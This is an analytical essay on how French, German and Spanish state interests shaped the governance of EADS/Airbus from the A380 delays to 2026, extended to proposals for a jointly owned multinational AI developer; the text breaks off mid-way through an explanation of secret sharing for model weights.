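In June 2005 Airbus still believed it could catch up within four years. EADS shares fell 26 percent on 14 June 2006, the day after the second delay became public. By October 2006 Airbus expected to deliver 70 fewer aircraft by the end of 2009 than it had first planned, and deliveries were running two years late on average.

The delays would reduce operating profit by 4.8 billion euros and cash by 6.3 billion between 2006 and 2010, according to the record of a hearing at the French National Assembly. Airbus made an operating loss of 572 million euros in 2006, after a profit of 2.3 billion in 2005. EADS as a whole stayed in profit only because its other divisions did well.

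Parity contributed indirectly to the wiring failure, though the senators report no veto by either side behind it. Airbus kept the old division of work when it became a single company in 2001. Le Grand and Ries say the partners had negotiated that division more on territorial and political grounds than on industrial ones. Hamburg had filled in part of the River Elbe to make room for its share of the A380. A head of Airbus could ask the national factories to use the same methods, but could not easily take work from a factory that did not.

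### How Power8 divided the job cuts

Airbus's recovery plan to save money, Power8, raised the question of which country would suffer. Airbus was due to present the plan around 20 February 2007 but called off the announcement because the shareholders could not agree on where to build the A350 XWB, its next long-distance airliner, according to AviationPros' *10,000 Airbus Job to be Cut, But Where?* (2007). The French prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, confirmed the number of job losses before the company did and said his government would oppose any layoffs.

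Gallois presented the plan on 28 February. Airbus would shed 10,000 posts over four years, about half of them held by temporary staff and contractors. The table sets the cuts beside the number of Airbus employees at each country's sites, as listed in the Senate report:

| Country | Posts cut | Airbus employees | Cuts as a percentage of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4,300 | 21,650 | 20 |
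| Germany | 3,700 | 21,350 | 17 |
| Britain | 1,600 | 9,500 | 17 |
| Spain | 400 | 3,000 | 13 |

The percentages overstate the loss of permanent jobs, because the employee figures leave out contractors, but they show how evenly Airbus spread the cuts. France's figure includes 1,100 posts at the central headquarters in Toulouse, which served all four countries. Excluding the headquarters, France lost 19 percent. One would expect such an even split from a political bargain, but it could also have come about without one, because most of the cuts were in administration and each country had its own administrators.

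The Washington Times (2007) reported that Airbus planned to look for investors for one plant each in France, Germany and Britain (Méaulte, Nordenham and Filton), and would sell or close another in France and two more in Germany. Toulouse won final assembly of the A350 XWB, and Hamburg got more work on the smaller A320 family in compensation. FlightGlobal reported that the plan also settled how the two cities would share future final assembly.

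The open disagreement over the A350 delayed the cost-saving plan by little more than a week. The plan carried a charge of 680 million euros and was supposed to save 2.1 billion euros a year by 2010, according to a Bloomberg report in American Machinist (2007).

### The July 2007 reform

By mid-2007 even the people who ran EADS's double leadership had turned against it. Le Grand and Ries found that the chairmen and division heads, not the chief executives, held the real power. Arnaud Lagardère, one of the chairmen, told them this was unsatisfactory. The board could veto senior appointments inside each division, so the chief executives could not choose the managers below them.

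The core shareholders agreed on a reform after a weekend of tense negotiations and announced it on 16 July, when the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, met the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, at Airbus in Toulouse. Rüdiger Grube of DaimlerChrysler became sole chairman and Gallois sole chief executive. Enders moved to Airbus, with a Frenchman, Fabrice Brégier, as his deputy. Lagardère's *EADS core shareholders decide on changes in management and leadership structure* (2007) promised "the best man for the job", subject to keeping the balance between the founding shareholders.

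HeraldNet's *EADS drops power sharing* (2007) judged that the shareholders had not fully escaped national rivalry, since the top posts would alternate between France and Germany every five years. That is fair, but the reform also let the chief executive approve smaller investments alone and appoint the managers of the main subsidiaries, apart from the head of Airbus. Merkel said that the Germans were "very happy", according to CBS News' *Airbus Parent Abandons Dual CEO Structure*.

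In return for the agreement, the French state gave up the chair of the company that managed Sogeade, the French holding company, which its representative had held until then. From October 2007 the post belonged to Lagardère, even though Lagardère was reducing its stake in EADS while the state kept its own. The Cour des comptes reports that officials presented this as compensation for Arnaud Lagardère's consent to the reform, and criticises the state for making a permanent concession to solve a temporary problem.

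### The failed merger with BAE Systems

In September 2012 news leaked that EADS and BAE Systems planned to merge. EADS's shareholders would own 60 percent of the combined business and BAE's 40 percent. The two companies would have the same directors, managers and dividends but remain separately listed, so each could keep its most sensitive national assets in their existing legal home. Together they had revenue of 73 billion euros and 226,000 employees, more than Boeing.

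The negotiators wanted to keep governments out of corporate strategy. They aimed for France and Germany to own about nine percent each of the merged company, according to *BAE-EADS Merger*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI. EADS's shareholders would have owned 60 percent of that company, so France's 15 percent of EADS would have become 9 percent. The German state bank KfW was planning to build up a stake of about 12 percent of EADS, which would have become only 7.2 percent, so Germany would have had to buy more shares to match France.

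The governments had different ways to stop the deal, and wanted different things from it:

| Government | Formal power over the deal | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Golden share in BAE | Limits on French and German influence, to protect BAE's work for the Pentagon |
| France | Vetoes under the EADS pact | A continuing veto on strategic decisions, and the operational headquarters in Toulouse |
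| Germany | None of its own, though Daimler had a veto | A stake equal to France's, and long-term guarantees for German jobs |

British takeover rules gave the companies until 10 October to declare their intentions, and they ended their merger talks that day. In a statement quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *BAE, EADS Terminate Merger Talks* (2012), they blamed government interests that "cannot be adequately reconciled with each other", but did not name any government.

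Most of the evidence suggests that Germany blocked the merger. RNZ's *BAE, EADS call off merger* (2012) cites a BBC report that Germany was fundamentally opposed and that the companies stopped once this became clear. IndustryWeek's *Failed EADS-BAE Merger* reported that Peter Hintze, the German government's aerospace coordinator, campaigned against the merger and warned of job losses as elections approached. RUSI writes that France was starting to accept the nine percent target, and contrasts this with the German position. The Cour des comptes adds that the state with the most threatened factories had to take the public blame for the failure, by which it means Germany, whose military aircraft plant at Manching would have come under BAE's management.

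The German defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, rejected this explanation, according to DW's *Merger of aircraft firms stalls*. He had an interest in doing so, but the deal did have other weaknesses. Daimler and Lagardère both said publicly that they disliked the price. The merging companies had not consulted the British or French governments in advance, although both could veto the merger, and the leak left the governments four weeks to settle questions about defence secrets, headquarters and jobs. German opposition was probably decisive, but the deal might have failed without it.

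Germany's reasons for objecting are less clear. The Independent's *The failed EADS and BAE merger and how Merkel's wings were clipped* argues that Merkel wanted as many shares as France and had little interest in influence over the company. The settlement that followed in December, which gave France and Germany equal stakes, fits that view. Australian Aviation's *EADS-BAE merger collapses over gov't opposition* instead emphasises Germany's fear of losing influence, because the plan put the civil headquarters in France and the defence headquarters in Britain. Equal shares would not have removed that fear or protected Manching.

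The companies probably lost only small efficiency gains when the merger with BAE collapsed. EADS had expected savings and other gains of 750 to 900 million euros, or about one percent of combined revenue. The Cour des comptes thought the plan made more sense as a conglomerate than as an industrial project. The larger loss was strategic, because EADS had wanted more defence work to protect it from slumps in the airliner market, and BAE would have brought a large American business.

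### How much of the damage came from parity?

The most detailed inquiries into these disputes are official French ones, so they may favour France. The German embassy declined to give evidence to Le Grand and Ries on the grounds that the German government owned no EADS shares. Academic research on the A380 has mostly covered other questions. *Learning from a Drastic Failure* (Dörfler and Baumann, 2014) examined how organisations learn from such failures. It found that even imperfect, improvised responses can help by forcing changes and raising awareness, preparing the way for more systematic solutions.

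Le Grand and Ries wanted to abolish the double leadership, but they called governance far from the only cause of the A380's problems, because EADS's other programmes had the same governance and had not run into similar trouble. They thought the structure was too weak to correct mistakes in time once a project became complex enough. The comparison with other programmes soon became less convincing, as EADS's A400M military transport aircraft, which seven European and NATO governments had ordered together, reached its first customer in 2013, about four years late.

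Boeing offers a better test, since it had one headquarters and no national shareholders to balance. It planned to deliver its first 787 in May 2008 but delivered it in September 2011, 40 months late, while the first A380 was about 18 months late. Boeing had given much of the 787 to outside suppliers to share the cost and risk, including the wings, which Japanese companies built, and sections arrived at its factory unfinished. In June 2007, a few months before Boeing announced the first of these delays, the French senators recommended that Airbus also give somewhat more of its work to outside suppliers.

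A delay as bad as the A380's can therefore happen without parity. In both cases, distant factories built complicated sections, and the company in charge learned too late that they would not fit or were not ready. McMillan (2024) attributes Boeing's wider decline to executive incentives, financial engineering and poor governance, which are failings of an ordinary private company.

Parity still made Airbus's problem worse in at least two ways. It protected the national factories that kept their own methods, and it led managers to lobby governments for the top jobs while the wiring went wrong. Parity is a less convincing explanation for the engineers' poor command of the software or their managers' optimism. Ending the double leadership also did not fix the programme immediately. Airbus (2008) announced another change to the delivery schedule in May 2008, seven months after the reform took effect,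 because moving from hand-wired aircraft to normal production was proving difficult.

Power8 gives a rough idea of what it cost Airbus to spread its factories across several countries. Airbus expected 12 percent of the plan's improvement in profit to come from reorganising its sites and concentrating on its main business, and another 3 percent from final assembly. Together, these come to about 315 million of the 2.1 billion euros in yearly savings. The true cost of spreading the work was probably higher, because the plan left most of the national division in place. Cheaper purchasing and lower overheads, where any company might have looked for savings, made up 63 percent of the improvement.

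Airbus also had financial problems that no shareholder pact could control. It sold its aircraft in dollars but paid half its costs in euros, and the senators estimated that each ten-cent fall in the dollar cost it 1.2 billion euros in revenue. The House of Commons Trade and Industry Committee (2007) also listed the weak dollar among the company's main challenges. Airbus never recovered the roughly 25 billion euros it spent developing the A380. Perfect wiring would not have brought in more customers for such a large aircraft, and Aviation Week's *Analyzing The Airbus A380's Premature End* attributes the loss to a misreading of the market.

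### What the balance made possible

EADS would probably not have been formed without parity between the French and German sides. In 1999 the German company DASA demanded half of the merged firm in its negotiations with British Aerospace, which refused. DASA then made the same demand of Aerospatiale Matra, and the French accepted before anyone had compared the two companies' contributions. Aerospatiale Matra had revenue of 12.3 billion euros that year, and DASA had 9.2 billion. The Cour des comptes found that the merger undervalued the French assets, partly because DASA had much more cash. France accepted these terms because it feared that the Germans and the British would merge without it.

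National balancing evidently did not prevent Airbus from catching up with Boeing, which was free of it. Airbus's share of world airliner deliveries rose from 15 percent in 1990 to 52 percent in 2006, a year of crisis in which it delivered 434 aircraft to Boeing's 398. Part of the rise came before EADS existed, but the older consortium also divided its work by country. McMillan finds that Boeing now trails Airbus.

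Dividing production between countries also gave governments a reason to support Airbus financially, since politicians in France or Germany would probably not support an airliner built entirely in the other country. The German authorities helped to finance the A380 buildings in Hamburg, and French taxpayers paid to widen roads and bridges so that the wings could reach Toulouse. Governments also lent Airbus money for new aircraft, which it repaid over time.

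An aircraft maker can obtain public money without shared ownership, as Boeing has. The French senators, who were arguing for more aid to Airbus, estimated American support for Boeing's civil business at about 600 million euros a year, much of it through research for NASA and the Pentagon. But the United States had a military budget about twelve times France's and could support an aircraft industry without a partner.

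## Airbus since 2013: state stakes without formal vetoes

Within two months of the failed merger with BAE Systems, the owners of EADS agreed to end the pact that had let the French and German sides veto each other since 2000. The agreement allowed Daimler and Lagardère to leave, while the French, German and Spanish states remained shareholders. When the company announced the deal in December 2012, its chief executive, Thomas Enders, promised that the board and the executives alone would decide strategy and industrial projects, and that they would run operations "without any outside interference from specific shareholders".

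### A smaller pact

The three states signed a new shareholder agreement on 2 April 2013. According to the law firm that advised Germany, they jointly held about 29 percent, while the old pool had held just over half (*New Reduced <30% EADS Shareholder Consortium In Effect*, Mondaq, 2013). Lagardère sold its whole stake for 2.28 billion euros.

The states had good reason to stay below 30 percent. Under Dutch law, shareholders who act together and gain 30 percent of the votes in a listed company must offer to buy everyone else's shares. Three governments with a voting agreement count as shareholders acting together. At 190 euros a share, roughly the market price in October 2026, buying the rest of Airbus would cost the states about 110 billion euros.

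The three governments also capped their individual holdings, at about 12 percent each for France and Germany and 4 percent for Spain. France started with 15 percent and had to sell. The governments had to keep any shares above their caps in separate accounts, without voting rights, until they sold them. AFM's *The French Government*, an entry for 16 April 2013 in the Dutch regulator's register, lists 112.1 million French shares but 243.6 million votes, presumably those of all three governments. If those votes represented the governments' combined 29 percent, France owned about 13 percent at that point and still had to sell some shares.

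At the end of 2025, France and Germany each held 11 percent of Airbus and Spain held 4 percent, according to the company's *Information Notice 2026* (2026). The other 74 percent included 0.64 percent that Airbus held itself.

A state's percentage can rise without any purchase, because Airbus sometimes buys back its own shares and cancels them. In April 2026 shareholders renewed the board's authority to buy back up to 10 percent. The last column of the table assumes that Airbus uses all of it, cancels the shares, and buys none of them from the states:

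| State | Cap agreed in 2012 (%) | Holding in June 2026 (%) | After a full buyback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | about 12 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Germany | about 12 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Spain | about 4 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Total | about 28 | 25.7 | 28.6 |

A full buyback would therefore use up France and Germany's remaining room and bring the group within 1.4 percentage points of the threshold for a compulsory bid.

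The states have pre-emption rights over each other's shares, so if France wants to sell, Germany and Spain can buy first, but the caps on their stakes limit how much they can buy. Germany could buy only about another 1.2 percent of Airbus before reaching its 12 percent cap, and Spain is already at its limit. If France wanted to sell its whole stake, the other two would have to renegotiate the caps or let France sell most of the shares on the market.

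In the new pact, the three states also promise to vote against changes to certain governance rules if any one of them asks. Spain, with 4.1 percent, can therefore call on nearly 26 percent of the votes, enough to block a change to the articles whenever turnout is below about 77 percent. Under the terms Airbus announced, no state can require the others to vote for anything, whereas the old pool voted as one block on everything.

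### How the 15 percent ceiling works

Airbus' *Proposed Articles of Association (Post-Conversion)* (2015), a draft from the company's change to a European legal form, sets out what happens to a shareholder who goes above 15 percent. Suppose an investor builds up a stake of 18 percent:

1. Airbus sends the investor a notice as soon as it learns of the breach. The investor immediately loses the votes and dividends on the excess 3 percent.
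2. The investor has 14 days to show that it has sold the excess. If it fails, it loses the votes and dividends on all 18 percent.
3. Airbus can then transfer the excess 3 percent to a special foundation without asking the investor, who receives depositary receipts in exchange. The investor can now use its remaining 15 percent again.
4. The foundation votes the shares it has received. It must sell them once it has held them for six months, or earlier if its own holding reaches 15 percent of Airbus.

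An investor who ignores the ceiling loses control of the excess shares but keeps their economic value. This probably makes the rule easier to defend in court than confiscation.

The exemption for the three states' group dates from 2 April 2013, when they signed their pact, and covers each member while it stays in the group. It has no upper limit, so under the articles France could raise its stake from 11 to 20 percent. Only the caps in the pact and the 30 percent rule in Dutch law prevent this. If the pact ended, the ceiling would apply to each state separately, although a state already above 15 percent could keep its stake.

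A bidder for the whole company can also exceed the ceiling, but only if it ends up with at least 80 percent of the shares. France and Germany together own 21.6 percent, so a bidder could get at most 78.4 percent without their shares. The two governments can therefore stop a takeover by not selling. Neither France nor Germany can do this alone or with only Spain's support.

### Defence companies instead of shareholder vetoes

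The settlement ended the French and German directors' vetoes. It provided for a board of 12 with at least eight independent members, and required most directors and two thirds of the executive committee to be EU citizens.

The governments' remaining special rights concern defence. Airbus agreed to put sensitive French military assets into one subsidiary and sensitive German ones into another, which it called "national defence companies". Each is meant to have three outside directors, all of whom need the consent of the government concerned, and two of the three must also sit on Airbus's main board. Two of the main board's twelve directors therefore need French consent and two need German consent, while Spain has no such right.

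France and Germany hold consent rights under separate security agreements with Airbus, and a government that refuses consent is plainly using a veto. Airbus's announcement that there would be no vetoes is still accurate on a close reading, because it rules them out only for groups of directors and for shareholders at their meeting. The two governments would presumably keep their consent rights even if they sold all their shares, much as a government's vote under the Treaty of Almelo doesn't depend on owning part of URENCO.

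Germany gained more from this exchange than France did. The French state gave up its veto over large acquisitions and alliances. It already had a contract about its nuclear missiles, and the 2015 draft refers to an *amendment* of the French security agreement. The German government had no formal rights to give up, because it had relied on Daimler, and it gained its own shares, a security agreement and a say over directors.

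### Who chooses the directors?

Accounts of the settlement differ on the board. Pocock wrote in *EADS Cleans Up Its State Shareholder Act* that France and Germany would each have two seats and would probably keep nominating the chairman and chief executive, perhaps in rotation. Airbus, however, had announced only a right to consent for the two governments.

Under the 2015 draft of Airbus's articles of association, the board proposes each director and the shareholders vote. The board must take its undertakings to France and Germany into account, but it does not have to accept either government's candidate. A candidate without the board's support needs two thirds of the votes at a meeting that represents at least half of the company's capital. Even at the lowest permitted turnout, France, Germany and Spain together could not reach that threshold without other shareholders' votes. The directors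 choose their own chair and chief executive.

A right to consent gives a government less power than a right to nominate. Germany can reject candidates until Airbus offers one it likes, but it cannot put a trusted official on the board itself. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a company that wants to avoid a public refusal will ask the government first, much as Lagardère did under the old pact.

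Nearly all of the directors on the board that shareholders approved in April 2026 have made their careers in business, and they do not appear to be government delegates. They include Oliver Zipse, the head of BMW, and Henriette Hallberg Thygesen, who runs the Danish defence company Terma. According to Airbus, the board had four Germans, three French members, two Britons (one of them also American), one Spaniard, one Dane and one Norwegian.

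Airbus reported that 92 percent of its board was independent at the end of 2025, counting every director except the chief executive. This figure is weak evidence of independence from governments. If the arrangement for outside directors still works as announced, four of the directors counted as independent had to be acceptable to the French or German government.

### The end of the joint fighter

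France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 to develop a new fighter and the systems that would fly with it. Spain joined in 2019. The main German contractor was Airbus, and the main French contractor was Dassault Aviation, a family-controlled company that builds the Rafale. The two firms fought for years over control of the work.

France's interests in fighters lay mostly with Dassault, although the French state owned as much of Airbus as Germany did. This had already affected the 2012 settlement, in which EADS, which then owned 46 percent of Dassault, promised to consult the French state before voting those shares and to give it first refusal on any sale. Pocock notes that the Dassault family held 50.55 percent, so EADS could not have outvoted the family. The right to buy was probably more valuable to France than the right to be consulted, because France could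 use it to keep the shares from a foreign buyer.

The German and French governments ended the FCAS fighter project. *Merz und Macron begraben FCAS-Projekt* (2026), on the aviation site aero.de, summarises media reports of 8 June 2026 that the two countries were pulling out and that only a small remnant of the cooperation would continue. The reports cited people close to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron.

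By the next day, Airbus was saying publicly that it could develop its own fighter and pressing for a fast political decision, as *Nach FCAS-Aus* (2026) reported. Eight German firms then offered to develop a new combat aircraft. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, welcomed the offer but wanted to examine it carefully first, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Pistorius bremst Euphorie* (2026).

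In early July, Airbus chairman René Obermann called the governments' decision to stop the project "the right step" and justified it on grounds of honesty (*Airbus verteidigt Aus von Eurofighter-Nachfolger FCAS*, 2026). Two weeks later he urged Europeans to give up "industrial nationalism" in defence (*Airbus plädiert für Ende von Industrienationalismus*, 2026). These views are compatible if national claims to the work had already ruined the joint fighter, but the second is somewhat at odds with Airbus's offer to build a fighter without the French.

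In October the German government still had to choose between a national programme and the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing. Michael Schöllhorn, who runs Airbus's defence division, said in an interview that GCAP would give Germany something closer to a bomber, according to aero.de's *Mit GCAP hätten wir eher einen Bomber* (2026). This suggests that he preferred the national programme, but the decision was the government's to make.

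These events only partly support Enders's promise. Governments never needed shares or board seats to decide which military aircraft Airbus would build, because they are the customers, and no company will develop a fighter that no air force has agreed to buy. The 2013 rules did not change this power. It matters less for Airbus as a whole, since defence and space brought in 18 percent of its revenue in 2025. Airliners brought in 70 percent, and governments do not order most of them.

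The French state seems to have lost influence as a shareholder. In 2026 Airbus was able to offer publicly to build a rival to France's next fighter, and the French side no longer had directors who could block such a project. Any sensitive assets for a German fighter would presumably go into the German defence company, where only the German government has a right of consent.

Some investors suspect that German interests have gained influence over Airbus in the absence of formal vetoes. AlphaValue, a stock research firm, asked in October who really steers Airbus's defence strategy, in a note that a forum user reposted (chmuller (2026), in *Incohérences chez AIRBUS*). The analysts found it ironic that Airbus, after fighting Dassault for years over control, might join GCAP, where others had already taken the main roles. They suggested that German industrial interests might conflict with the group's,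 or that the chief executive, Guillaume Faury, was struggling to impose a coherent strategy.

This is an outsider's guess about what goes on inside the company, and Schöllhorn's interview, published the day before, points away from GCAP. The division's behaviour also has a simpler explanation. The division owns 46 percent of the Eurofighter consortium and would eventually have no fighter to build without a successor, so its managers would want a new programme whatever the German government thought.

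### A Spanish chair and four German managers

The 2026 changes in Airbus' leadership were company decisions. In April the board chose Amparo Moraleda, a Spaniard, to replace Obermann as chair on 1 October (Airbus, *All resolutions approved by shareholders at 2026 AGM*, 2026). For more than fifty years, every chair had been French or German (afm.aero, 2026). Moraleda, who had worked at IBM and the Spanish utility Iberdrola, had been a director since 2015 and led the committee that handles nominations.

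The nationality rules in the old pact would have prevented this appointment. Until then, Pocock's 2012 guess about the top jobs had held up well. Obermann, a German, had been chairman since 2020, beside a French chief executive, and from January to September 2026 another German, Lars Wagner, headed the airliner business. The old pact had prescribed exactly this combination for a company with a French chief executive, but it had ceased to bind anyone thirteen years earlier. Habit, or quiet pressure from the French and German governments, had apparently preserved much of what the written rule required.

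Wagner's appointment alarmed some people in France. Writing in the Greek aviation magazine *Ptisi* in October, Karaiosifidis (2026) described a gradual but clear shift of power towards Germany and a French debate about whether the old balance was ending. Wagner, who came from the German engine maker MTU, and Schöllhorn are German, as are the finance chief, Thomas Toepfer, and the head of personnel, Carmen-Maja Rex. Faury remains chief executive, and another Frenchman, Matthieu Louvot, runs the helicopter division. Going by the company's figures, the two divisions run by Germans brought in 88 percent of revenue in 2025.

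The balance of nationalities on Airbus's board may be shifting slightly towards France. After the board's meeting on 1 October, Airbus named Christophe Fouquet, head of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and Florent Menegaux, head of Michelin, as directors, according to *Airbus stellt Verwaltungsrat personell neu auf* (2026). Both are French. ABC Bourse's *Airbus remanie son conseil d'administration avec les départs de René Obermann* (2026) reported that Obermann was leaving and that Jean-Pierre Clamadieu, a French director, would follow. If the newcomers take those two seats, the board will have gone from three French members and four Germans in April to four French members and three Germans.

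Executives' nationalities are a poor measure of government influence, since a German finance chief does not take orders from the chancellor. A government's request for a particular person, such as Lagardère reported in the case of Gallois, would be better evidence. The debate does show that people in France still expect nationality to affect Airbus's decisions, especially about where to put its factories.

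The next test will be who succeeds Faury as chief executive. Atlantico's *Airbus : Lars Wagner, l'Allemand qui pourrait succéder à Faury* (2026) names Wagner as the favourite to take over in 2027, and links Germany's growing influence at Airbus to the future of the A320, the company's best-selling airliner. A change in 2027 would come before Faury's term as a director ends in 2028. A Spanish chair makes it easier to appoint a German, because Germans would not then hold both top posts.

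If the board chose Wagner, the French government would have few formal ways to resist. The chief executive has to be a director, so shareholders would vote on the appointment, and France could cast its 10.8 percent against. But a candidate the board proposes doesn't need a two-thirds majority, and the states' promise to vote together covers changes to the governance rules, not the choice of directors. France would have to persuade the board beforehand or find allies among the investors who own the three quarters of the company that the states don't.

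## Proposals for an AI developer owned by several governments

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose in *Airbus for AI* that middle powers such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom combine their AI efforts in one company, modelled on Airbus, that could compete with the leading American and Chinese companies.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes a project in which the United States would own just over half and its allies the rest. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that once ran the main global system of communications satellites. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

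Two other designs resemble Airbus less. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has argued for a public research body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "open global investment", in which foreign governments and citizens would buy shares in the private companies that develop AGI.

| Design | Owners | Votes | What members give up | Who holds the model weights |
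|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus for AI | National companies, public labs or partnerships | Undecided | Separate base models and separate products | Each national entity holds its own adapted models; undecided for the shared ones |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States (52%), other countries and private investors | By equity, for countries only | Frontier training outside the project | The founding countries each hold an encrypted part |
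| A body with CERN's rules | Member states, without shares | One per state | Secrecy and a yearly contribution | Everyone, if it publishes its models |
| Open global investment | Shareholders from any country | By share, under each company's articles | Only the price of the shares | The company |

None of these proposals appears to cite URENCO. That is a surprising gap, because model weights are as hard to guard as centrifuge designs.

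### National labs as the owners

Tan and colleagues think the middle powers have enough money and talent but spread them too thinly. They count over $18 billion in public commitments to AI infrastructure across the G7 countries in 2024 and 2025, but a single country's programme might still have only $30 million for a new model. Government support for a private national champion has not solved the problem either. In mid-2025, the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in France.

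Their joint company would work like this:

1. Each country chooses a national entity to take part. It could be a private company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership.
2. The entities pool computing power and experts for pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.
3. Each entity adapts the resulting base model to its own language and customers, which is part of what engineers call post-training. It owns the adapted model and runs it in local data centres.
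4. The joint company sets a common product strategy and brand, so that customers deal with one supplier instead of twenty.

Tan and colleagues compare the national entities to flag-carrying airlines, which buy Airbus aircraft and fly them under their own names. Some entities would also help build the base models, so they would be suppliers as well as customers.

The proposal leaves the company's ownership open. The options include a merger like the one that created EADS, a cooperative like the early Visa, whose member banks owned the card network, and a loose federation of independent labs. Tan and colleagues expect the answer to be "something bespoke" and give no voting rule. A merger would be hard to negotiate because it would require valuing a public laboratory with no sales against a private company with investors. The founders of EADS avoided a similar argument by agreeing in advance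 on an equal split.

The proposal calls for starting with four labs. It also suggests a smaller start, with two labs and ten people working for three months. This team would need about 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip), costing about $150,000. It would build on existing open models and could show that the partners can work together, but not that they can train a frontier model, for which the proposal mentions a price of $2 billion.

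Tan and colleagues also reject permanent national quotas, so the division of work could change as some labs improved and others fell behind. Their proposal differs clearly from Airbus in this respect, although they say Airbus's division of work was a form of specialisation that made production more efficient. The French senators who investigated the A380 viewed it less favourably.

The members would give up less than URENCO's partners did. Tan and colleagues ask them to unify their programmes but do not propose a ban like the Almelo treaty's on exploiting the technology outside the joint firm. A national entity could presumably leave with its adapted models and continue its work independently.

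Custody of the base models is also unresolved. Engineers normally need a model's weights to adapt it, so every national entity would probably hold a copy. URENCO, by contrast, uses black-box centrifuges, which can be run without access to their design. Copies in many countries would matter little if the company published its base models, as many publicly funded labs do. Tan and colleagues see good reasons for openness, but warn that open source is not a business model.

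They also acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft. In the 1960s, airliners had a few large customers, many of them national airlines, so governments could guarantee demand. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people and release new models every few months. Governments would therefore have to help mainly with computing power, research and talent. A country could also turn its national entity into a public utility, with a regulated return on its computing equipment. The regulator might let the utility write off that equipment in two or three years, since models age quickly.

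### How Intelsat divided its votes

Forethought's plan takes its voting rules from Intelsat, a satellite organisation. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to jointly own and manage a global satellite system. Members voted in proportion to their use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent.

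The United States had a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so at least one European country had to agree.

For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply the missing votes, so the Europeans could delay a launch for two months but could not stop it alone. URENCO's Joint Committee has no such time limit. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, so they rarely needed these rules.

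The United States had secured a quick agreement by promising to renegotiate it later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. They also required COMSAT, the private American company that had managed the satellites, to hand over management by 1979. By then the Americans had already got much of what they wanted, including satellites in high, fixed positions that developing countries could use with simple ground stations.

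The 1973 agreements also made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. Intelsat competed with domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries drove down its prices, and its rules against price discrimination extended the cuts to poor countries. The United States had less interest in winning over developing countries after the Cold War, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat.

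### An American majority in an AI project

Forethought suggests nine founding members for the AI developer. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chip manufacturing depends on their companies. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. France, a co-owner of Airbus, is not on the list either.

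The equity would go to four groups:

- The United States would get 52 percent.
- The other eight founders would share 15 percent.
- Countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves, would share 10 percent. Half of this would be in equal parts and half by population.
- The remaining 23 percent would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

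An equal split would give each of the eight smaller founders 1.9 percent. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors, so an unequal split could leave a founder such as New Zealand without a seat. Companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes. Forethought does not say whether the votes on their shares would be cancelled or pass to the governments.

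A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include releasing weights, deploying models and setting the basic goals that developers train into the AI.

The plain-English draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal omits the second condition, so two thirds of the votes would be enough for a major decision even if most of the founders objected. Britain or Japan would have good reason to insist on the version in the main text.

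The main text would require members to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty is looser on this point also. It allows a member to use more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model if the project approves and the member accepts checks that the model is not learning to automate AI research.

This restriction is much broader than URENCO's. The Almelo treaty covers only one method of enrichment, but Forethought's treaty would cover any large training run. It would also bind private companies in the member countries, including the American ones that lead the field. The project would hire one or more of these companies, and Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

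Countries outside the project would have reasons to comply as well. Those in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the models, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all trade in AI and its products.

As with Intelsat, the first treaty would be temporary. The members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This timing might disadvantage the smaller members. Intelsat's European members expected the American technical lead to shrink before they renegotiated, but a country with effective control of AGI could be in a stronger position than when it signed the first treaty.

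Forethought published the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. It tentatively prefers such a project to three alternatives:

- An American government project would put fewer limits on one country's power and so carry a greater risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship.
- Regulated private companies would be more likely to race each other.
- A project led by the United Nations would be harder to set up, and vetoes in the Security Council could paralyse it.

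Its main doubts are that an international project would be slow and bureaucratic, and that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would.

### Dividing the weights among nine countries

Forethought wants to prevent the United States from taking the finished AI for itself. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

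A standard way to do this is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, the number *k*, and then choose a random curve

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

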